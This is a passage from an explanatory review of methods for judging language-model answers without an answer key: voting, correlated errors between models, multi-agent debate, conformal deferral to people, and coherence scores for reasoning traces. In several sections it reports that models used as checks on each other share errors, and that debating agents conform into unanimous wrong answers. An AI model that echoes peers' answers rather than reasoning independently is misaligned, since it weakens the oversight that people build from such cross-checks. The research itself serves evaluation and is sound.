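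The large drops on common sense look like a scoring problem. If GPT-OSS-20B averaged 63% but its most common answer was wrong on 61% of questions, it must have given the right answer at least 39% of the time, on average, on those questions. With votes that close, the most common answer should often change from one set of samples to the next, but on this benchmark it differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases.

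Two-option questions are in one respect the least favourable setting for voting, because all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same and can't split the vote. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nevertheless consider them the best setting for it.

### Does voting in mathematics need a verifier?

Voting clearly helps in mathematics. A majority vote uses no verifier, so the evidence doesn't fit Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' explanation that verifiers can filter out wrong answers there. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain voting over 512 runs raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 91.8% to 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from 78.9% to 92.9% on the HMMT contest. The answer key served only to score the result. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports a rise from 58.9% to 76.0% for GPT-OSS-20B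 on the February 2026 HMMT. Both models were in the study that found no consistent gain.

A better explanation is that the right answer to a maths problem is often the model's most common one, even when single runs are unreliable. *Consensus is Not Verification* supports this with results on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the most common answer was wrong on only 4% to 26% of problems, depending on the model. In those cases, one wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong responses, compared with 20% to 63% on AIME problems. These shares of wrong responses overstate how concentrated errors are in general, because they cover only problems where the most common answer was wrong.

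The study's warning about shared errors still has support. When several models failed a MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, although the problems weren't multiple choice. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet correlations between models, measured with Cohen's kappa, reached 0.35. Kappa already discounts a shared preference for one letter, so some models must have reacted similarly to particular strings. Agreement can therefore arise without any knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it arises this way on real questions. All the models date from 2025 and are well behind the frontier, so the size of these effects may differ in current systems.

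### How well agreement predicts correctness

Agreement can be a useful confidence score even where voting doesn't raise accuracy. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* with 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers by running each question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

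Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between the majority share and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was never strong, but it was always positive, which counts against the idea that agreement only reflects shared error. The next table shows how well a majority share of at least 0.8 indicated a correct answer on GPQA. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's rounded figures. The likelihood ratio is the rate of such high agreement when the majority was right divided by the rate when it was wrong.

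| Model and prompt | Results with high agreement | Wrong, given high agreement | Wrong, given lower agreement | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% | 1.9 |

High agreement among the largest model's repeated answers hardly changed the odds that they were correct, because its answers agreed on most questions whether or not they were right. Ding concludes that agreement is least reliable as a sign of correctness in the most consistent model.

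However, GPT-4.1 did much worse here than it usually does. Its majority answers were right 48% of the time on GPQA and 17% of the time on AIME, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports 66.3% on GPQA Diamond and 48.1% on the 2024 AIME. It scored 67% on GPQA in an independent evaluation quoted in *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade*. With 66% accuracy, at most about 44% of the high-agreement answers could have been wrong, and only if every error had come with high agreement. The actual share would probably be much lower.

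Differences in the participants' prompts may explain part of the gap, since unreadable answers counted as wrong. They probably don't explain all of it, because Ding got the same 48% when he reran 48 of the questions with a fixed prompt.

His check on Anthropic's models raises more doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average majority share of 0.94 on those 48 questions, but only 58% of its majority answers were correct. The Next Web (2026) reports that the same model scores 94.2% on GPQA Diamond. The 36-point gap suggests a problem with the questions, the answer key or how the answers were collected. Ding acknowledges that some items appear mislabelled, including one where the key lists B but every model chose D. If the key was wrong on many questions, some of the "confident errors" were correct answers, and agreement predicts correctness better than his correlations suggest.

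The format of a question can also create agreement. Ding shuffled the order of the four options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 56% of questions, and the mini model's on 35%. An evaluator who reruns a multiple-choice question with the options in a fixed order may therefore be measuring a model's preference for a position. Shuffling the options between runs is an easy remedy.

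### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where a model gives the same wrong answer across repeated runs, which they call self-consistent errors. They took the model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers implied one another. In open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that repeating the question won't expose.

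The team also tested how well the entropy of the grouped answers separates wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores were almost inevitable, because the team had defined self-consistent errors by their lack of variation, but they still show that repeated runs offer no protection against such errors.

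Comparing answers with a second model's may help catch some errors that one model makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Llama3.1-70B is five times larger, so the overlap may be low because it answered many of the questions correctly.

### Errors that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The 9.6% found by Tan and colleagues is compatible with these results because it is a share of all of one model's self-consistent errors, including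 those on questions that the other model got right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa with c<sub>obs</sub>, the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, as the observed agreement, and c<sub>exp</sub>, the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies, as the agreement expected by chance. This measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' replacement, CAPA, keeps the formula but counts only matching answers. If a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has m options, then:

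$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average of} \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o) \qquad\qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

The sum runs over a question's options, and p<sub>1</sub>(o) is the probability that the first model gives to option o. If only the chosen answers are available, each gets a probability of 1.

To compare the measures, imagine two models that each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both right on the same 70 questions and both wrong on another 10.

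| Measure | Same wrong option on 8 of the 10 | Same wrong option on 3 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CAPA | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Shared training data may be one reason, and faulty answer keys may be another. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so questions with a wrong reference answer make up a larger share of its apparent errors, and two strong models will often give the same correct answer to those questions. It is unclear how much of the trend faulty keys explain.

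Shared errors limit how much is gained by combining models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but an evaluator can't tell which one from the vote. Finding the best single model also requires an answer key, so an evaluator without one might still prefer the vote to picking a model at random.

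Using models from different developers seems an obvious way to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why the benefit may be small. If two models accept false claims at rates e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, and r is their error correlation, the share of false claims that both accept is:

$$\text{false agreement} = e_1e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

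When both error rates are 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping r at 0.36 reduces it from 9.8% to 6.8%.

Their measurements on 15 open-weight models gave similar results. The team read each model's verdicts from its internal signals using two methods. With the first, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, r also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An evaluator who adds a less accurate model for diversity may therefore gain nothing.

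### When convergence is informative

An evaluator can estimate how strongly convergence supports a conclusion by running the same model, with the same prompt, temperature and grouping rule, on similar questions that have a trustworthy answer key.

For example, suppose the most common answer is right on 150 of 200 such tenancy questions, and the runs are unanimous on 120 of those 150 and on 10 of the other 50. Unanimity is then four times as likely when the answer is right (80% against 20%), and 92% of unanimous answers are correct. On harder questions, where only half of the most common answers are right, the same likelihood ratio would make a unanimous answer 80% likely to be correct. But the ratio may be lower on harder questions if more of them involve common misconceptions, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest estimating it again for each new model.

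When different models agree, the evaluator also needs evidence from outside the answers that the models' errors are largely independent. This evidence can come from measuring how their errors correlate on questions with known answers, or from looking at how they reached their answers. Two models that worked from different documents or used different methods have fewer ways to make the same mistake than two that read the same summary. The models also have to answer without seeing each other's conclusions.

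Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no answer key. They ask two models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. Passing doesn't show that the models are independent, because they also pass if both accept the false claim and reject the true one.

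Calibration is hardest for conceptual questions, because there may be no similar questions with known answers, and a rate measured on physics or tenancy law may not apply to philosophy. Failure to converge, like incoherence, is easier to interpret than convergence. If ten runs split six to four on whether an argument is valid, at least four of them are wrong.

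## Convergence after models discuss a question

Some systems let models read one another's answers before they reach a conclusion. These models agree far more often than models that answer separately, but their agreement is weaker evidence, because a model may have changed its answer only to match the others.

### How a debate works

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of one model, or several different models, work on the same question. Researchers call each participant an agent. A typical debate runs as follows:

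1. Each agent answers alone and writes out its reasons.
2. A program compares the answers and ends the debate if they all match.
3. Otherwise, each agent receives the question, its own last response and the other agents' responses, and then keeps or changes its answer.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the agents agree or run out of rounds.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave three AI judges up to five rounds to reach unanimity and took a majority vote if they failed. *ARLArena* (2026) requires only that more than half of the agents agree. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), researchers introduced such debates between models in 2023 and reported gains for GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, reasoning and writing biographies. Later critics replied that sampling more answers and voting, without debate, would have produced much of the gain.

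### Why agreement after discussion means less

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Here is what happens if they don't talk, if they all adopt the majority's answer, and if they all adopt the answer of one agent picked at random:

| | Unanimous | Group's answer is right | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
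| No discussion | 37% | 78% | 93% |
| All adopt the majority's answer | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| All adopt a random agent's answer | 100% | 70% | 70% |

When agents follow the majority, the convergence rate rises from 37% to 100%, but the group's answer does not improve. Unanimity also becomes a weaker sign of correctness, because the agents now agree even on questions where they used to disagree.

Real agents also read each other's reasons, which might help them find mistakes. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories of debate that lead to different conclusions about whether discussion helps. In the first, agents update their beliefs by counting their neighbours' answers, and discussion doesn't change their average chance of being right. In the second, the responses help agents infer what the question is about, so discussion can be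 more accurate than a majority vote under some conditions.

### Separating correction from deference

The final convergence rate can't show which of these happened, so researchers also track how answers change. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, define the vulnerability rate v as the share of right answers that become wrong in the next round, and the recovery rate r as the share of wrong answers that become right. If a share a of answers was right before the round, then afterwards:

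$$\text{share right} = a(1-v) + (1-a)\,r$$

Discussion improves accuracy only if the agents' initial accuracy, a, is below r/(r + v), where r is the recovery rate and v is the vulnerability rate. With v = 10% and r = 20%, agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55%, but agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. So a recovery rate above the vulnerability rate is not enough to show that discussion helped.

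The oracle gap is the share of questions that at least one agent got right minus the share the group got right. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), at least one agent was right on 84.3% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 74.3%. The gap overstates how much knowledge the group lost, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, and the oracle gap would be about 70 points.

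Researchers can also compare how correlated agents' correctness is before and after discussion, or compare the effective number of votes calculated from that correlation. Agents that always agree are right or wrong together, so they count as one vote. This is true whether they corrected one another or merely deferred, so the effective number of votes measures how little their final agreement adds but does not establish whether the discussion was worthwhile.

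Agents may also change their answers because they get a second look at the question. A fair test therefore needs a control group of agents that revise their answers the same number of times without seeing other agents' answers.

### How often debates end in unanimous error

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate ten-option questions from eight subjects over four rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and on 469 of those (23.9%) all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The share ranged from 12% in mathematics to 35% in law. Of the 2,195 questions on which the models agreed from the start, they finished in agreement on a wrong answer on 117 (5%).

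Agreement before the discussion was a much better sign of correctness than agreement reached through it. This doesn't show that discussion caused the errors, since the disputed questions were presumably harder and some may have had faulty answer keys. Of the standard methods that Wang and colleagues compared, debate followed by a majority vote was the most accurate, ahead of voting without discussion.

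Bertalanič and Fortuna had teams of ten copies of a small model work for three rounds on arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers and on hard questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic. In the control condition, called self-correction, each copy revised its answer alone. Both conditions ended with a vote.

| Model and task | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after self-correction | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers fixed in debate | Oracle gap (points) |
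|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 58.8% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 5.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 20.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 39.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard subjects | 60.7% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 13.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard subjects | 62.0% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard subjects | 45.0% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 24.3 |

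Self-correction did better than debate in every comparison, though chance could explain the differences for Llama. Debate also used two to three times as much text. In another control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen's arithmetic accuracy in this control was 63.2%, higher than when its agents read reasoning about the problem they were solving.

The most dramatic result, Ministral's collapse in arithmetic, may be an artefact of the limit on response length. Its responses in the last round of debate averaged about 338 tokens (words or parts of words), and the limit was 350, so many were probably cut off before they reached a final answer.

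The paper's explanation is also doubtful. It attributes the oracle gaps to conformity, but the team with the largest gap adopted the majority's answer least often. The paper also argues that voting must have cancelled the gains on the hard subjects, because Qwen and Ministral agents corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they lost of their right ones. But a single Qwen answer was right about 57% of the time. At that accuracy, about 7 in 100 answers turn wrong and 8 turn right, so there was almost no gain for voting to cancel.

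### Small gains and more shared errors

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with voting and with solitary reflection, using three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three rounds of debate improved on a vote over the first answers by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. Debating agents were unanimously wrong more often than agents that reflected alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

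After the debate, Qwen's majority answer was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and all three agents agreed on a wrong answer on 9.8%. About nine in ten of the group's errors were therefore unanimous, so checking for disagreement would have missed most of them. In longer debates on questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone.

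To find out when agents changed their minds, the team also interrupted them just after they had read the other responses and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that later changed their answer, 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed it while reflecting alone. Much of the reasoning that agents wrote after reading the others therefore probably justified a decision they had already made. But the agents also responded to each other's reasons, not just to how many others gave an answer. Qwen agents moved about twice as far towards another agent's answer when they saw only its reasons as when they saw only the answer.

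Some of the questions had no reference answer. Discussion increased unanimity among Qwen agents most on moral trade-offs (by 37 points) and public policy (by 34 points). Because the researchers designed the moral trade-offs so that both sides were defensible, a higher convergence rate on them is not evidence of better reasoning.

Larger models can also lose accuracy after discussion. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, asked a small OpenAI model, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B to determine the outcomes of 1,189 real-world events from search results. Their vote was right 82.9% of the time without discussion and 76.1% of the time after one exchange of reasons. On the questions both methods covered, discussion lost 117 correct answers and gained 37. Kota blames persuasive but mistaken arguments. This is plausible, but no control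 group had models revise their answers without discussion, so the instruction to reconsider may have caused some of the loss.

### When debate overturns a wrong majority

The strongest results in favour of debate come from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Agents had to work out each character's type, discussing one character at a time. The share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, from 6% to 47% with six and from 3% to 36% with eight.

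Part of this gain may come from going through the puzzle one character at a time rather than from the exchange of arguments. That is a better method than answering all at once, and no control group used it without discussion. A stronger model could also break ties in the final vote.

Even so, the study found that stronger agents were better at resisting a mistaken group. Among agents that began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0% of the time. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figure was as low as 3.6%. These reversals were rare but contributed more to the final score than any other kind of change. Model strength mattered most, while a second pass through the puzzle, the order of discussion and visible confidence scores had no clear effect.

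Model size may explain some of the conflict between studies. *L-MAD* (2026) tested debate on legal reasoning. Discussing until the agents agreed generally beat voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters, but voting did better for models with 8 billion. Batra and colleagues, like Bertalanič and Fortuna, used models with no more than about 10 billion parameters, and the larger models in the other studies are also much less capable than the best current models. Training can also help small models. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a mixed team of small models trained for debate gained 5 points on average from discussing its answers.

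### Different models and new evidence

Combining different models should help if they make different mistakes, an argument that *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) traces to earlier work on ensembles. The results are mixed. Wu and colleagues found modest gains from diversity when the team already contained strong models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), teams of different models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, only occasionally beat the best team of identical models. A diverse team often includes weaker models, which can mislead the others as well as correct them.

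Adding new evidence seems more promising, because it gives agents a reason to change their minds that doesn't come from the other agents. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that copies of one model reading the same documents raised few new points in the second round and mostly adjusted their existing judgments. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), agents search different sources between rounds. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a rule that requires a search if the first round ends in disagreement.

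### An alternative to stopping at consensus

Wang and colleagues propose acting on the group's answer only when the alternatives have become implausible, and otherwise passing the question to a person. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the threshold for "implausible" from questions with known answers:

1. After a chosen round, each agent gives a probability for every option. Let P(y) be the average probability for option y.
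2. For each of n calibration questions with known answers, calculate the score s = 1 − P(correct option). A high score means that the agents gave the right answer little chance.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every option with P(y) ≥ 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, or none, a person decides.

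For example, with 199 calibration questions and α = 0.05, q is the 190th lowest score. If that score is 0.90, the system keeps every option with an average probability of at least 0.10. Suppose all three agents favour option A, and their average probabilities are 0.85 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.03 for C. A consensus rule would act on A, but under the conformal rule the system keeps A and B and refers the question to a person.

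If the new question comes from the same population as the calibration questions, the method guarantees that the options it keeps include the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. The new question's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 200, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190. The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are poor.

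Even with the 95% guarantee, fewer than 95% of the answers the system acts on may be right. If 60 of 100 questions go to a person with the right answer among the options, and the system acts on the other 40 and gets 5 wrong, coverage is 95% but the system's accuracy on those 40 is 87.5%. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one option is left.

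Wang and colleagues tested that kind of early stopping anyway, with α = 0.05. The accuracy figures below cover questions resolved before the last round:

| Subject | Resolved by consensus | Accuracy | Resolved by conformal rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.8% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| Engineering | 90.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
| Law | 87.7% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 90.0% |

The system is more accurate because it declines to answer some questions, not because it reasons better. In law, it left almost all questions to people. After the final round, the conformal rule flagged 81.9% of the 586 unanimous errors but also 31.9% of the 3,434 correct unanimous answers, so reviewers would recheck more than two correct answers for every error they caught. A much simpler rule, which flagged any answer with an average probability below 0.95, caught 79.4% of the errors and flagged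 26.8% of the correct answers. The conformal rule's advantages are its guarantee and the list of remaining options it gives the reviewer.

A follow-up, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), extends the guarantee to early stopping by checking how often the group was right in similar past debates. The extended guarantee needs further assumptions and was very loose in the paper's main tests. On the ten-option questions, its upper limit on wrong actions was 38% of questions. The actual rate was 4.4%, and even acting on every final answer would have been wrong on only about 16%.

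Both methods depend on calibration questions, which are usually unavailable for conceptual questions. Without them, an evaluator can still send disagreements to a person but can't calculate how often the remaining answers will be right.

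## Coherence scores for written reasoning

A coherence score needs only one reasoning trace, while measuring convergence takes several answers to the same question. Coherence scores are therefore attractive to evaluators who have no answer key and little expert time. They compare the steps of a single argument, unlike the philosophers' measures of coherence, which compare separate reports. The value of a score depends on which faults in the reasoning lower it.

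### Two definitions applied to one trace

Researchers use "coherent" in at least two senses. In the first, a trace is coherent if no step contradicts an earlier step or the question. In the second, which Lee and Hockenmaier use in their survey, everything a step relies on must already have appeared. If a model writes "Next, we add 42 to 16" without explaining where the 42 came from, the step is incoherent in this sense.

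They show how coherence differs from step validity by deleting one step from a correct trace. The same can be done with trace A of the pencil problem, where the model calculates 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 20 = 76, then 76 ÷ 4 = 19. Without the subtraction, the reader has to guess where the 76 in "76 ÷ 4 = 19" came from. The division is still valid, because 76 follows from the question and the first step.

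| Trace | Steps that contradict nothing earlier | Steps whose inputs have appeared | Valid steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | right |
| A, without the subtraction | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | right |
| C, which starts with 12 × 8 = 88 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | wrong |

The shortened trace scores 1 under the first definition and 0.67 under the second, or 0 if a trace is given the score of its worst step. Trace C receives the maximum score under both definitions but is the only trace with a wrong answer.

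Annotators using the second definition can also disagree about how much a trace has to spell out. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, one group of annotators treated the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step and another did not.

### Similarity and entailment between steps

The first widely used scores compared the meaning of sentences. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 of them. The input is the question and the trace. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. With h<sub>i</sub> for step i and s<sub>j</sub> for sentence j of the question, two of the scores are:

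$$\text{alignment of step } i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{self-consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\, p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when two sentences have similar meanings, so alignment is high if a step resembles something in the question. The team calls the average alignment over all steps "faithfulness", meaning consistency with the source. For self-consistency, a second model estimates the probability p<sub>contr</sub> that two steps contradict each other, and the highest p<sub>contr</sub> of any pair determines the score for the whole trace.

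To test the scores, the team damaged correct traces, for example by repeating a step or changing a number. On each of six datasets, the best group of scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 1.00 with whether a trace had been damaged. On real model output that people had marked for errors, the best correlations were 0.54 to 0.82. These are the highest figures across many scores and error types, so an evaluator who had to choose a score in advance would do worse. Cut-offs didn't transfer between datasets. One that picked out traces with repeated steps in one dataset would have flagged nearly all the intact traces in another.

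Similar sentences can have very different logical roles, so Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, tested whether each step follows. Their program splits a step into premises and a conclusion, and then calculates:

1. the probability that the premises entail the conclusion, according to a model trained to recognise entailment;
2. one minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts the question or an earlier conclusion;
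3. the information gain, which is how much easier the step makes it to predict the model's answer.

With base-2 logarithms, the information gain of step i is:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i)}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } i-1)}$$

A step that raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8 has a gain of 2 bits, and one that only repeats an earlier step has a gain near 0. Each of the three scores for a whole trace is the lowest value in that trace. In one of the paper's examples, a model explains what keeps the Moon in orbit. It reasons that the Moon is a moon and the Earth is a planet, "so the moon and earth are planets". The premises don't entail this, so the trace gets a low score even though its final answer, the Earth's gravity, is right.

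The gain is measured towards the model's own answer, not the correct one, so a step that leads firmly to a wrong answer also scores well. On school maths problems, the entailment and contradiction scores correlated at most 0.31 with people's ratings of coherence, compared with 0.26 for the best ROSCOE scores. Prasad and colleagues leave arithmetic errors for calculators to handle.

Later evidence is less favourable to both methods. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, had five open-weight models reason about factual claims, then damaged the traces to varying degrees with faults meant to be realistic. The average ROSCOE score correlated with the amount of damage at only 0.06 to 0.10. The correlations for ReCEval and an AI judge were about 0.05 or lower, and those for the team's own score were 0.24 to 0.29,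 which is still weak. The comparison may favour the team's method, because they designed both the score and the damage. Even so, it suggests that ROSCOE's near-perfect results depended on the kind of damage used in the original test.

### Rubric scores from an AI judge

Most evaluators now use a language model to grade the reasoning trace. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the full response, the correct answer and a rubric. The model marked four qualities from 1 to 5: coherence, utility (whether each step helps and is calculated correctly), factuality and "faithfulness", which the rubric defines as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. The trace's score is the average of (mark − 1)/4 across the four qualities, so marks of 5, 5, 4 and 3 give 0.81.

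Ten people labelled 500 samples to check the judge's scores. The judge was within one point of them 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The 78% is easy to reach on a five-point scale, since a judge that always gave a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is better evidence that people and the judge respond to some of the same things.

It is less clear that the coherence mark measures coherence. The marks for coherence, utility and faithfulness correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98. These qualities may occur together in the traces, or all three marks may reflect the judge's overall assessment. The judge was also given the correct answer, which could lower all its marks for a trace that reached a different one. An evaluator without an answer key can't reproduce this set-up and might get different marks. Across all traces, the total score correlated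 at only 0.15 with the verdicts of a model trained to score individual steps.

A rubric can at least separate judgments of validity from judgments of coherence. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes in words what each score means for validity and for coherence. For example, a response with one unexplained transition gets a 3 for coherence, and a response with an error that invalidates its conclusion gets a 1 for validity. Nobody has yet tested whether raters can apply the two scales consistently.

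### Scoring the structure of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, score a trace by the role each sentence plays. The roles come mainly from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into a claim, the data for it, a warrant that links the data to the claim, backing for the warrant, a qualifier that states how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal that raises an exception or alternative. Kim and Yang add two from psychology: monitoring ("Wait, I need to be more careful") and evaluation, which is judging a result. The score takes four steps:

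1. A program splits the trace into sentences, and a small language model gives each sentence whichever of the eight labels apply.
2. The program compares each sentence's labels with a list of ten allowed combinations and finds the closest. The sentence's score is the number of labels the two have in common divided by the number that appear in either. A plain claim scores 1 and a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5. The average over all sentences is V.
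3. The program then counts transitions between the labels of neighbouring sentences. Going from a warrant to a claim is good, going from monitoring to a qualifier is bad, and many others are neutral.
4. It combines the two parts:

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{good} - \text{bad}}{\text{all transitions}} + 1\right) \qquad\qquad \text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C$$

The score does not depend on whether the sentences are true. In an example from the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions, and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. The model correctly worked out "weaker" from standard electrical potentials. It then assumed that the extra protons in acid speed up the reaction and concluded "faster", but the correct answer is "slower". When it double-checked its work, it reviewed the half it had got right and then repeated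 the false premise. The trace's 15 sentences have an average V of 0.90. Of the 27 transitions, 14 are good and none are bad, so C is 0.76. The total is 0.86, higher than the model's average of about 0.61 on sets of questions from the same benchmark.

A sound trace can also score badly. GPT-OSS-20B correctly diagnosed a patient who had been ill for six weeks. It noted that the condition requires one to six months of symptoms and ruled out two alternatives, but its trace scored 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute the low score to hesitant reasoning and suggest that the model probably recalled the answer. But one sentence rules out an alternative since the patient had suffered no acute stress, and it scores 0 only because a rebuttal is not on the list of allowed combinations. This could be a serious flaw in medicine or law, where good reasoning consists largely of weighing alternatives.

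The main evidence for TRACE is a correlation of 0.74 between average scores and average accuracy across seven models and 39 benchmarks. Kim and Yang chose the lists of good and bad transitions by trying many versions and keeping the one that correlated best with accuracy, so the figure is probably too high. Averages can also correlate because models hedge more on hard benchmarks. Right answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than wrong ones on average, too little to tell whether a particular answer is right.

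### "Local Coherence or Global Validity?"

Developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the reasoning steps, which earn no reward of their own. They trained a very small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on the school maths problems in GSM8K and compared its written reasoning before and after training.

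They call a trace coherent if it contains none of four kinds of error:

- false premise: the model misreads the problem or assumes something it doesn't state;
- false rule: the model applies the wrong operation or leaves out a necessary step;
- calculator error: the arithmetic is wrong;
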